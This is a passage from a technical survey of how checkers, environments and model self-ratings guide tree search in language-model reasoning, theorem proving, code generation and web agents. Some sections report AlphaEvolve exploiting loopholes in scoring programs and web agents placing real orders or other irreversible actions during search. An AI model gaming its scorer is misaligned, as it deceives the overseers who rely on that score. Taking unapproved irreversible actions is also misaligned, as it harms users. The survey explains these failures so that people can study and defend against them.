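Other systems check one tactic at a time. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) runs Monte Carlo tree search inside Lean. The model proposes six tactics at a node, Lean runs them, and only those that succeed enter the tree. The program also discards any tactic that leads back to a state already on its path. When a tactic splits the goal into independent subgoals, the search must prove all of them.

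A typical check is quick, with a median time per tactic of 12 milliseconds before reinforcement learning and 43 milliseconds after it. Training had counted every tactic equally, however much work it did, so the model learned to pack more work into each. On the 151 theorems that every compared version solved, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2. Lean still guaranteed that the proofs were correct, but the number of steps had become a poor measure of effort. The final model, with only 1.7 billion parameters, solved 79.9% of the miniF2F test set using up to 32 searches per theorem. The full test took about three hours on 32 A100 GPUs and 800 CPU cores.

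### Legal steps and promising steps

A step in Lean can be legal and still lead nowhere, like 8 + 8 = 16 in the game of 24. Suppose the task is to prove that some whole number has a square of 49. If a tactic supplies 6, Lean accepts it and leaves the goal 6² = 49, which can't be proved. Supplying 7 is equally legal and leaves a true goal. A step can also be harmless but useless. After proving x < 8, the generator could go on to prove x < 9, x < 10 and so on, and Lean would accept every line.

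The checker therefore narrows the search to legal steps, and something else must choose among them. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes most earlier proof searches as scoring open nodes with a hand-written rule or a trained model and expanding those that score well. *IneqAgent* (2026), which proves inequalities, combines a language model's score with one based on Lean's results and features of the proof text. Correctness still depends on Lean alone, so a bad ranking cannot make an invalid proof pass, but it can use up the budget before the search reaches a valid one.

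### Accepting a finished proof

Lean's placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing piece of proof so that people can work on an incomplete file. *IneqAgent* allows it in an unfinished candidate, as long as the rest compiles, but not in a finished proof. A search that tested only whether the file compiled could accept a proof that contained only "sorry". *LeanTree* (2025) found less visible gaps, tracing false accepts in proof searches to tactics that search Lean's library for a usable result.

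Wang and colleagues filter out the placeholder before running a tactic, and they check the finished proof separately from the search tree. A tactic can postpone part of its work or create extra definitions, so the tree may show the theorem as solved when something is still missing. Their program therefore restores the original theorem, replays the chosen tactics from the start, and checks the result with Lean as usual. They count a theorem as solved only if its proof passes this check.

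A sound final check matters even more when a system trains on its own proofs, because accepting an invalid proof could teach the model to repeat the error. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes one such system, AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. AlphaProof searches over steps in Lean to prove or disprove a statement, then trains on each verified proof. Its full method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025.

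AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned 28 of the 42 points. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

### Pass, conflict and unknown

The failed claim that t < 4 shows why two verdicts are not always enough. A proof can fail because the claim is false, or only because this attempt to prove it didn't work. A search that treated every failure as a refutation would wrongly prune a great many branches.

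*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate how many valid steps a checker fails to prove. It breaks textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 small steps, each with a verified proof in Lean. An automatic solver proved 10.9% of the steps in the benchmark's own, simpler proof language, and an AI agent using GPT-5.6-sol raised the total to 29.6%. A search that discarded every step this combination couldn't prove would have lost about 70% of these provable steps. The solver returns "unknown" for input it does not support, so the search can continue.

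A deterministic checker can sometimes prove that a partial solution cannot lead to a correct one and identify the earlier decisions responsible. CORE, a system by Song and colleagues, gives each partial solution one of three verdicts: pass, fail with a conflict, or unknown. A conflict is a set of earlier decisions that no correct solution can contain together.

In their example from the game of 24, the numbers are 1, 3, 4 and 6. The generator starts with 1 + 3 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 6. It continues with 4 + 6 = 10 and then 4 + 10 = 14, which misses the target. The checker tries every way of combining 4, 4 and 6, finds that none makes 24, and returns the first step as the conflict. The search then goes back to the start, whereas an ordinary search would go back one step and try something else with 4 and 10. From the start, it can find 3/4, then 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, then 6 / (1/4) = 24.

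The program also stores the conflict, so it skips any later candidate that contains the same combination without another check. This can avoid many checks when an early error is detected late. Suppose decisions 1 and 2 are incompatible, but the failure appears only at decision 5, and each decision has four options. A search that goes back one step at a time may try 4³ = 64 combinations of decisions 3, 4 and 5 before it changes decision 2.

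The proof of a conflict must cover every possible continuation. One failed continuation is not enough, nor is running out of steps the generator suggested. When the checker has no such proof, CORE backs up one step and stores nothing. If the stored conflicts are all sound, they never cause the search to prune a correct solution. Song and colleagues prove that the search will also find a solution if one exists, provided that the choices are finite, the budget is unlimited, the checks never reject the start of a correct solution, and the generator eventually proposes every legal step. The last condition is hard to guarantee for a language model that samples four candidates at a time.

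They measured the reduction in checks on graph colouring, where the program must give each point in a network one of three colours so that no two connected points match. All the methods received the same suggestions in the same order and solved all 2,000 puzzles. On 30-point puzzles, step-by-step backtracking needed a median of 223.5 checks and CORE needed 134.5. On 18-point puzzles, the medians were 32 and 31, because easy puzzles require little backtracking.

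On the five tasks in the table, CORE averaged 84.2% with the language model Qwen3-8B, compared with 81.8% for Yao and colleagues' Tree of Thoughts. CORE used 12 checks per problem instead of 19, though this count doesn't fully reflect the extra work of proving conflicts. The largest gain, from 69.5% to 74.5%, was on Blocksworld, where the rules make clear which earlier move blocks a later one.

The mathematics scores need some caution because the published algorithm keeps searching when the final check rejects a solution. If Song and colleagues ran it this way on the two mathematics sets, they used the stored answers to help the search as well as to mark its results. That help would not be available for a new problem.

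CORE scored higher when the checker identified the specific decisions that caused a conflict. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 75.9%, but only 71.8% when the checker attributed each conflict to every decision so far. Using a model's guess about the cause as a soft hint gave 74.9%. The guesses were useful, but a wrong guess stored as a permanent rule could exclude the right answer.

### One program search and its loopholes

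A checker that returns a number can also rank candidates. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly to find versions that score higher. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains this with a small geometry problem, in which the program proposes the centres of circles and the aim is to maximise their radius.

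1. AlphaEvolve rewrites the function that proposes the centres.
2. The scoring program runs the function and rejects any output in the wrong form.
3. It calculates the radius r and returns it as the score, sometimes with a small penalty for numerical instability.
4. AlphaEvolve uses the scores to guide further rewriting.

The language model needs no special understanding of geometry for this to work. But the score covers only the cases that the scoring program tests. A pattern that holds in all of them may still fail in the next case, so a mathematician has to prove that it holds in general.

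The search will also find mistakes in the scoring program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes instead of solving the problem, a case of over-optimization. Some loopholes came from scoring programs that relied on cheap, unreliable language models. Others arose because the program tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

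A simple function shows how the second kind of loophole works. Suppose a solution must be a function that never falls below zero between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = 0.01 − sin²(100πx)

equals 0.01 at every one of those points, so it passes. Halfway between them it drops to −0.99. Testing twice as many points would catch this function, but the search could then find one that oscillates twice as fast.

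A better checker bounds how far the function can fall between the tested points. If the function is never steeper than L and the points are a distance d apart, it can fall by at most L × d / 2 from the nearest tested point. A function that is at least that high at every tested point is therefore never below zero. Here L is about 314 and d is 0.01, so the checker would require a value of at least 1.57 at each point and would reject a value of 0.01.

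### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Ordinary software tests have the same weakness because they check a program on a limited number of inputs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They used the original tests as the checker and much larger test suites as the ground truth. For most models, they sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

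One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One generated program also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but a larger suite exposed the error with decimals. Other programs failed on an empty list or became too slow on large inputs.

Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt. That share limits the accuracy repeated sampling can reach, so no number of samples would let these models match GPT-4o's single-attempt rate. Much of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests.

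Stroebl and colleagues also considered what happens when a wrong program does damage. If a correct program is worth 1, a false accept costs c, and a share q of accepted programs is correct, then an accepted program is worth q − c(1 − q) on average. This is positive only if

q > c / (1 + c)

If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good (c = 4), at least 80% of accepted programs must be correct to break even. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested, even ignoring the computation used. Solutions that passed only after many attempts were more often wrong, as with Rao and colleagues' mathematics problems.

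Iyengar's 2026 replication used the released programs and found a pattern that at first seems to contradict this. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this acceptance rate rose almost perfectly in step with model accuracy. MBPP showed the same trend across ten models.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar's figures are the share of wrong programs that pass. Both findings can hold because a strong model's mistakes tend to be hard to catch, but it makes so few that most of its passing programs are still right. Suppose all correct programs pass, and Vicuna-7B writes a correct program 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85% of the time. By the formula for the odds at the precision ceiling, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong,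 compared with about 5% of GPT-4o's, although the tests catch a much smaller share of GPT-4o's errors.

An average false accept rate can hide which problems have weak tests. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but many for a few. Adding tests to those few would reduce false accepts more than adding tests evenly across all problems.

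*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warns that imperfect software tests reject some correct programs as well as accept some incorrect ones. For example, a test that expects a list in one order will reject a correct program if the task allows any order. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that their tests never rejected a correct program, which may not hold for tests that a language model writes.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

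Proof checkers largely avoid the problem of thin tests, because a proof covers every case in its statement. However, the statement can still fail to capture the intended problem. The Lean theorem about squares and cubes establishes only that n is at least 64. If the original question asked for the smallest such number above 10, a full solution must also show that 64 qualifies. That is easy to show (8² = 4³ = 64), but the formal statement doesn't require it. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion if, for example, a translation error makes n both greater than 10 and less than 5.

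Translation is particularly risky when textbooks leave conditions unstated. Xie and colleagues point out that steps in mathematical analysis often depend on such conditions, for example that a quantity is not zero or that a series converges. A translator may produce a false statement by omitting the condition, or make the problem easier by adding one that is too strong.

Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean for training AlphaProof. A mistranslated problem could still serve as practice, since AlphaProof could prove or disprove the statement as translated. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand, because a proof of a different statement would have earned no points.

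Translating a large collection by hand is slow, so Xie and colleagues used several language models as reviewers. Each model compared the formal statement with the original problem and solution step. If any model objected, a person checked the statement, and the researchers kept it only if that person confirmed its meaning. The models could still all miss the same error, and Lean cannot detect it.

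## Using feedback from an environment

In some tasks, you can only find out whether a step works by carrying it out. A web agent, in which a language model operates a browser, learns what a button does by clicking it. A script that trains a prediction model has to finish running before the model's accuracy can be measured. Environment feedback shows what actually happened, while a prediction may be wrong. However, acting takes time, the same action can give different results on different runs, and some actions permanently change things outside the search.

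### Turning an observation into a score

Tree search needs a number for each node, and an environment often returns something else.

| Observation | Example | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Success signal at the end | A test shop reports how well the purchase matches the request | 1 or 0, or the share of requirements met |
| Error message | A script stops with an exception | The lowest score, with the message going to the generator |
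| Measured quantity | A trained model's accuracy on data kept aside | The measurement, rescaled or turned into a rank |
| Page or file state | A screenshot after a click | A model's rating of progress |

A fixed rule can produce the score in the first three rows, but in the last row the environment supplies only evidence, which a model still has to judge. Suppose the task is to put two cans of fruit from the same brand on a shop's comparison list. If the second can is from a different brand, the page may accurately confirm that it is on the list, but a model that overlooks the brand name will still wrongly accept the result.

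Measured quantities usually need rescaling, because the upper-confidence rule in Monte Carlo tree search works with scores between 0 and 1. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, used the lowest and highest measurements seen so far:

score = (measurement − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Min-max normalization converts accuracies of 70%, 78% and 80% to 0, 0.8 and 1. If a faulty script then reports 100%, those values become 0, 0.27 and 0.33. The gap between 78% and 80% shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.07, so it has little effect on the search.

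Selecting by rank avoids this squeezing. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) chooses the candidate ranked r out of N with a probability proportional to (N − r + 1)^(1/T), where a smaller T favours the leaders more strongly. With ten candidates and the paper's T of 0.2, the search picks the best one 45% of the time and the second best 27%. But the faulty script would still rank first.

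A search may also rely on a model to read the environment's measurements. Toledo and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the result from each run's printed output, so a misreading could misdirect the search even when the measurement was right.

### Language Agent Tree Search

In 2023, tree searches such as Tree of Thoughts scored text that the model had written without acting on it. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, added real observations to Monte Carlo tree search. The generator proposes several actions at a node, the program carries them out, and each new node records an action and its result. The language model scores the node only after seeing that result. The program combines this score with the agreement among the sampled actions:

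value = λ × model's score + (1 − λ) × agreement

For example, if the model's score is 0.8, three of five samples agree (0.6) and λ is 0.5, the value is 0.7. The search then follows the highest-valued actions to the end of the attempt and backs up the final result. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the program adds it to later prompts.

They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The method answered 63% correctly, compared with 38% for the best of 50 separate attempts. But the environment revealed whether each submitted answer was right, which is possible only when the correct answer is already known. Even with perfect feedback on final answers, accuracy fell to 37% when the search ran without the model's scores for unfinished attempts, since feedback that arrives only at the end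 is little help in choosing the first steps.

On HumanEval's short Python tasks, the search scored each program by the share of tests it passed, and it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 92.7%. The language model had written those tests itself, so running them could reveal only the errors they covered.

The third kind of environment was WebShop, a simulated store. The agent's purchases met more of the customer's requirements, averaging a score of 75.9 compared with 59.1 for the best of 30 separate attempts. The share of purchases that met every requirement rose only from 32% to 38%, or three more successes on the 50 instructions tested. Each attempt could end in a purchase. The program can reset a simulated store after a wrong purchase, but in a real shop it would have placed up to 30 orders to find the right item.

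### One search in a web shop

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, brought the idea to more realistic websites. In one of their tasks, the agent had to put two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand on a comparison list. Without search, it added the first can, returned to the homepage and lost its way. The search works as follows:

1. GPT-4o suggests an action for the current page 20 times, and the program keeps the five most common suggestions. One of them might add the first can.
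2. The program puts the pages that these actions lead to in a queue. Each page starts with the score of the page before it, because scoring them all immediately would mean more jumping between pages.
3. The program takes the highest-scoring page from the queue and shows GPT-4o the task and the screenshots so far. GPT-4o rates the page as a success (1), not yet a success but on the way to one (0.5), or a failure (0). The program averages 20 ratings. Four successes, twelve intermediate ratings and four failures would give (4 + 6) / 20 = 0.5.
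4. If the score is below a set threshold, the program gets new suggestions for that page and continues. When the next page in the queue is on another branch, it resets the website and replays the actions that lead there.
5. Once a page reaches the threshold, or after 20 pages, the program goes to the best page it has found.

In this task, the search backed out of several unsuccessful actions before it found a path that added the first can to the comparison list, searched for the second and added that too. The browser's back button would not have been enough to undo these actions, because it can lose typed text and the position on the page, and it would usually leave an unwanted can on the list.

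The search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of the related WebArena. On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues compared ways of scoring the same pages:

| Score for each page | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| One GPT-4o rating | 28.5% |
| Average of five ratings | 32.5% |
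| Average of 20 ratings | 37.0% |
| True success signal | 43.5% |

Errors in judging accurate screenshots therefore lowered the success rate by at least 6.5 points. A perfect judge could probably do better than the true signal, because that signal was 1 for success and 0 for everything else, including partial progress. When the same GPT-4o judge was used to re-rank complete attempts, the success rate levelled off at about 30%.

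### Getting back to an earlier state

A search over text can return to any earlier node by restoring that node's text in the prompt, but a search over an environment must also restore the environment's state. Otherwise, its next observation will belong to a different node.

Resetting and replaying is the simplest method, but a node 20 actions deep requires 20 replayed actions every time the search returns to it. The replay may also produce different results. If each action has a 98% chance of producing the same result as before, all 20 will match only 67% of the time.

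Software agents face both problems. They usually work in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) points out that replaying may mean recompiling the software and rerunning its tests, and that timing and outside systems can change the results. Freezing a running container and restoring it later is also unreliable, because background processes can lose their connections to one another.

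Saving a snapshot of the files is easier. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a program that uses git, a standard tool for tracking versions of files, to save the agent's working folder after every node. To return to an earlier node, it deletes new files, reverses edits and recovers deleted files. It restores only the files it tracks, so it would not undo a change to a database elsewhere.

Restoring the files also does not reset running programs. A web server that loaded the new code may keep using it after the old files are restored, and a test would then run on a mix of two nodes' states. *DeltaBox* (2026) argues that correct tree search must restore files and running processes together, and presents a system that does so in milliseconds.

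Zainullina and colleagues avoid backtracking. At each step, their generator proposes several actions and a trained model predicts which is most likely to lead to success. The agent carries out only that action, so the environment provides no feedback on the others. The researchers also run the agent several times from the beginning and use the trained model to choose one of the finished attempts.

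In a test on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 22.8% on its own, 32.4% when it compared actions at each step, 37.6% when it chose among ten attempts, and 44.1% with both methods. On the full benchmark, the model solved 40.8% with both methods and up to 15 attempts per issue.

### Actions that cannot be undone

No snapshot of a browser can cancel an order or recall a message. Koh and colleagues suggested blocking such actions with a classifier or with rules for particular sites. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, built the distinction into the search:

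1. Before acting, the program flags presses of the Enter key and clicks on buttons, unless the button's label suggests something harmless, such as "search" or "back". The search tries safe actions first.
2. After acting, the program examines the browser's network traffic. It treats requests that only fetch data as harmless and requests that submit, replace or delete data as destructive.
3. If the action was destructive, the program marks all earlier nodes as unusable and makes the current page the root of a new tree.

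Only about 37% of the flagged actions were destructive according to the second test. The false alarms only delayed useful actions, but a missed warning can cause damage because the second test comes too late to prevent it. Starting a new tree stops the search from relying on outdated pages, but it doesn't cancel an order the agent has already placed. If an agent must never take some action by mistake, the program has to block that action or ask a person first.

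To return to an earlier page, the program opens a second tab at the nearest page that has its own address and looks the same after a refresh, then replays the few remaining actions there. Before each action, it compares the page with a saved copy and stops if they differ. Using a second tab protects the page in the first, but both tabs use the same account, so an order placed in either one is real.

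With GPT-4o, the system solved 54.6% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues. Most of this improvement probably came from the agent rather than the search. On a subset of 155 tasks, the basic agent solved 47.7% without search, and better ways of proposing actions raised this to 54.8%. Adding a plain tree search then lowered it to 51.6%.

The share of tasks solved stayed at 51.6% when the program could handle destructive actions and jump to saved pages. It rose to 58.7% when the program also weighed safety and progress in choosing the next action, and to 60.0% when the replay check was added. The complete system solved only eight more of the 155 tasks than the version without search, so the benefit of the search is uncertain.

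### Simulating the environment

An agent can avoid side effects during search by using a world model, which predicts what each action would do. The search runs on the predicted results, and the agent carries out only the action it chooses. RAP, a 2023 method, used a language model as its world model, and Koh and colleagues proposed training a world model to make search by web agents safer.

The evaluator can then be wrong because the model predicts the wrong page or because the judge misreads the predicted one. Prediction errors compound with depth, as false prunes do along a path. The search may also over-optimize against the world model. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that every item is in stock, the search may choose a plan to buy something unavailable. To limit how far errors spread, the agent can carry out one step, observe the actual page and start a new simulation from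 there.

Zhou and colleagues compared their search with RAP, using GPT-3.5 for both. In the game of 24, where each step is simple arithmetic, their method solved 44% of the puzzles and RAP solved 40%. The gap was much wider on HumanEval, where their method could run the programs. It scored 83.8% and RAP scored 63.1%. This fits the idea that real observations matter most when results are hard to predict. But the methods also differed in how they scored nodes and learned from failed attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulating results instead of observing them.

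Simulation can also be used only to warn the user. Dihan and colleagues describe an earlier system, InferAct, that predicts an action's effects and alerts the user to risky ones. A false alarm then briefly distracts the user, and the search still relies on real observations.

### When validation scores mislead

A measured score can mislead a search even when no model acts as the judge. MLE-bench tests this with competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models. The agent writes a script to train a model, measures the model's accuracy and keeps improving the script. The final grade comes from a hidden test set.

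Toledo and colleagues gave their agents 24 hours for each of 22 competitions. A validation score guided the search. Each script calculated this score by splitting the available data into five parts. It trained on four, measured accuracy on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. At the end, the agent submitted the script with the best average.

Researchers tracked one agent over time and found that its validation results kept improving while its hidden test results levelled off and then fell slightly. To measure how much relying on validation scores reduced performance, they reran the searches with the hidden test scores as the evaluator instead. The share of attempts that earned a medal rose by 9.4 percentage points for Monte Carlo tree search and 12.4 for an evolutionary search, which combines and modifies earlier scripts. It rose by 15 and 16.6 points for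 two greedy searches, which always try to improve the current best script.

Much of the loss came from choosing which script to submit. When the agents searched using validation scores and test scores were used only to pick the submission, the gain was still 9 to 13 points. This closed the whole gap for the first two searches and more than 60% of it for the greedy ones, so the agents had often found better scripts than the ones they submitted. Submitting the top three scripts by validation score and counting the best recovered about ten points, but this helps only where the rules allow several entries. Choosing by test score also favors scripts that got lucky on the test set, so the true difference in quality is probably smaller.

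Toledo and colleagues called the problem over-fitting, meaning that the search had adapted to peculiarities of the validation data. Random error can produce a similar gap. Suppose 100 scripts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each calculates its score on a different random sample of 400 examples. A typical score will be off by about two points, but the highest will be about 85%. The apparent five-point gain comes entirely from choosing the maximum, since no script has adapted to its sample.

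Hambardzumyan and colleagues, whose team shared members with the earlier one, tested whether random error was the cause. They divided the data once, using 80% for training, 10% for scoring scripts during the search and 10% for choosing the submission. A separate program calculated every score, and the agent never saw the correct answers for either scoring set.

The results are the average percentage of leaderboard entries that the agent beat across 30 competitions. With these controls, the average rose from 71.8% after 24 hours to 76.0% after 72. When agents scored their own scripts on changing splits, it fell from 56.8% to 56.3% over the same period. The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains from the controls than these figures imply, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72.

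Choosing the submission with the data that had guided the search gave nearly the same results as choosing it with fresh data, and test performance kept improving either way. Over-fitting should have produced a clear gap, so most of the earlier decline seems to have come from inconsistent scoring. In some runs, a bug in the agent's scoring code produced a perfect validation score on any data, which no later script could beat. The experiment changed the splits, the access to answers and the scoring program together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The system still scored about four points lower than selection by test score would have, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that longer searches could still over-fit.

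### Flaky runs and slow results

A run is flaky if it passes or fails for reasons unrelated to the candidate, such as a network timeout. Repeating failed runs reduces false rejects but gives wrong candidates another chance. Suppose a correct candidate fails 10% of runs by bad luck and a wrong one passes 5% by good luck, with each run independent:

| Rule | False rejects | False accepts |
|---|---|---|
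| One run | 10% | 5% |
| Pass at least one of two runs | 1% | 9.75% |
| Pass both runs | 19% | 0.25% |

The last rule can reach the highest precision, so it is usually best for a final answer. The first retry rule suits pruning, where losing a good branch is a serious mistake. Neither rule helps if the same problem affects both runs, such as a website being down.

Slow feedback limits how much an agent can search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent using one graphics processor can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on demanding machine-learning tasks. Toledo and colleagues cut the time limit for each run from nine hours to four and found that performance did not drop and the agents produced more working scripts.

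Running candidates in parallel helps more if later candidates can build on earlier results. After 72 hours, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent reached 63.5% on the leaderboard measure with one processor and 76.0% with eight. When the eight processors were used for independent attempts and the best attempt was submitted, the agent reached only 65.2%.

An agent can sometimes build on earlier results without using a tree search. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, and a simple greedy search nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where improvements were common, and broader searches tended to do better where they were rare. Another agent, which started greedily and explored more widely once progress stalled, outperformed all six.

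## Asking the model to judge its own steps

Often no program can check a partial solution and there is no environment to try it in. The generator can still evaluate it, without training data or a specification. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can work because recognising a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. In the game of 24, checking that (7 − 1) × 4 makes 24 is much easier than finding that expression. But a tree search mostly needs scores for unfinished solutions, and a model has to do much of the remaining work to decide whether 4, 7 and 16 can make 24.

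### Four scores that need no training

The most direct score is a rating, where the program shows the model a node and asks for a number from 1 to 10 or a word such as "sure". The program may average several replies. If a node is hard to rate alone, the program can show the model several nodes together and ask which is the most promising. Each node's score is then its share of the votes. Yao and colleagues used votes for creative writing, where GPT-4 proposed five plans for a passage and voted five times to choose one. Members of the research team compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method produced each passage. They preferred the passage from the search in 41 pairs and the one from the single chain in 21, and found the other 38 pairs similar.

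A program can also read a probability directly from the model. Hao and colleagues ask "Is this reasoning step correct?" and use the probability that the next word is "Yes":

score = P("Yes" | problem, steps so far, question)

This gives a graded score in a single call, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The model may also put some probability on other words, such as "Correct". Dividing the score by P("Yes") + P("No") corrects for this.

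The average log-probability needs no extra question, because the model already assigned a probability to each token when it wrote the step. For a step of T tokens,

score = (1/T) × [ln P(token 1) + … + ln P(token T)]

where each probability depends on all the text before that token. Without the division by T, long steps would score badly just for being long. Three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each add up to −2.08, and six tokens with a probability of 0.6 each add up to −3.06, although the averages are −0.69 and −0.51. This score measures how likely the model was to write the step, which may have little to do with whether the step is right.

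Agreement scores an answer by the share of sampled solutions that end in it, so an answer reached by 12 of 20 samples scores 0.6. Submitting the most common answer is called self-consistency, or majority voting. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains when this works using a simple model with two possible answers, where each sample is right with probability p. As the number of samples grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if p is above 0.5 and almost certain to be wrong if p is below 0.5. With 25 samples, the majority is right 85% of the time when p is 0.6 and 15% when p is 0.4.

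### Two nodes in the game of 24

In the 4, 7, 8, 8 puzzle, the search must choose between the node 1, 4 and 7, which can make 24, and the node 4, 7 and 16, which can't. The program asks the model three times whether each set of numbers can reach 24. Suppose the replies are "maybe", "sure" and "maybe" for 1, 4 and 7, and "maybe", "maybe" and "impossible" for 4, 7 and 16. If "sure" counts as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "impossible" as 0, the averages are 0.67 and 0.33. The search therefore extends 1, 4 and 7 first, even though the model hasn't established that 4, 7 and 16 can't reach 24.

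When the score is the model's probability of answering "Yes", the wording of the question matters a great deal. A perfect judge would answer "Yes" to "Is this reasoning step correct?" for both 8 ÷ 8 = 1 and 8 + 8 = 16, so the search would have no reason to prefer either. The question "Can these numbers still make 24?" is about value instead. If the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.7 for the first node and 0.4 for the second, the search again correctly prefers the first.

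The other two scores work poorly for this puzzle. Log-probability favours the step the model is more likely to write, which may well be 8 + 8. Agreement on the final number is useless because every attempt is supposed to end in 24, and if agreement is measured on the formula instead, the votes are split among several correct formulas. In Yao and colleagues' 2023 tests, the most common output among 100 GPT-4 chains was correct for only 9% of puzzles.

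### When ratings prune the tree

Wang and colleagues varied the evaluator in Yao and colleagues' Tree of Thoughts to see how much the ratings contributed. GPT-4 proposed the steps each time. When GPT-4 also rated them, the search solved 76% of Yao and colleagues' 100 puzzles and cost $159.87. When the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, it solved 72% and cost $33.53. Success fell steeply when the program pruned nodes at random, and it also fell when the program asked for one rating per node instead of three.

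The search therefore needed an informative evaluator, but a cheap one worked nearly as well as an expensive one. A weak generator reduced performance much more. When GPT-3.5 proposed the steps and GPT-4 rated them, the search solved only 38% of the puzzles. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the tree search did considerably worse than simple voting over complete chains.

A test on small crosswords showed the weakness of pruning by self-judgment. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 fill a five-by-five grid one word at a time. After each word, the program asked the model whether each remaining clue could still fit the letters in place, and it dropped the branch if the model called any clue impossible. On 20 puzzles, the search got 60% of the words right and completed four puzzles (20%), while single chains got 15.6% of the words right and completed 1% of the puzzles.

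However, the model sometimes pruned a grid that was already correct, because it did not recognise a rare word. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found correct grids for four puzzles, including three that the pruned search failed to solve within 100 steps. But it submitted only one of the four, and its share of correct words dropped to 41.5%, so pruning was still worthwhile.

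Such errors are more frequent because a single "impossible" ends the branch. Suppose the model wrongly calls a clue impossible 5% of the time, independently for each clue. With eight clues left, a good grid passes the check with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and it has to pass a similar check after every word.

### Combining several scores

Hao and colleagues' Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which Zhou and colleagues tested, uses one model to propose actions, predict their results and help score the steps in a Monte Carlo tree search. Wei and colleagues point out that each score covers the current state and action rather than the whole history, which keeps the judgments short.

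In 2023, the method solved 64% of a set of Blocksworld block-stacking problems using the 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, while a single reasoning chain almost always failed on them. Hao and colleagues then compared the scores separately and together. One score, the number of goal conditions already met, comes from a fixed rule rather than the model's judgment, although the rule is applied to a state that the model predicts.

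| Scores guiding the search | Blocksworld problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Model's evaluation of the step | 14% |
| Goal conditions met | 21% |
| Log-probability of the action | 46% |
| Log-probability and goal conditions | 88% |
| All three | 91% |

Asking the model for its opinion was the least useful of the three signals, adding only three points to the result from log-probability and a simple rule. Hao and colleagues note that log-probability was informative near the goal but less reliable far from it, where a count of completed conditions can help guide the search.

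For the school word problems in GSM8K, the model breaks a problem into smaller questions and answers each several times. The program combines the model's rating of how useful the question is with the agreement among the answers:

score = usefulness^α × agreement^(1 − α)

If α is 0.5, a usefulness of 0.9 and an agreement of 0.4 give a score of 0.6. If agreement falls to 0.1, the score drops to 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Multiplying the scores makes it harder for a confident rating to offset an answer that changes from sample to sample.

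With ten rounds of search, the method answered 48.6% of the GSM8K problems correctly, or 51.6% when it combined the answers from all its rounds, compared with 46.8% for a vote over ten separate chains. On the first 300 problems, agreement alone gave 49.0%. Adding the usefulness rating gave 50.3%, a difference too small to mean much with so few problems. Adding log-probability to agreement instead lowered the result to 44.3%.

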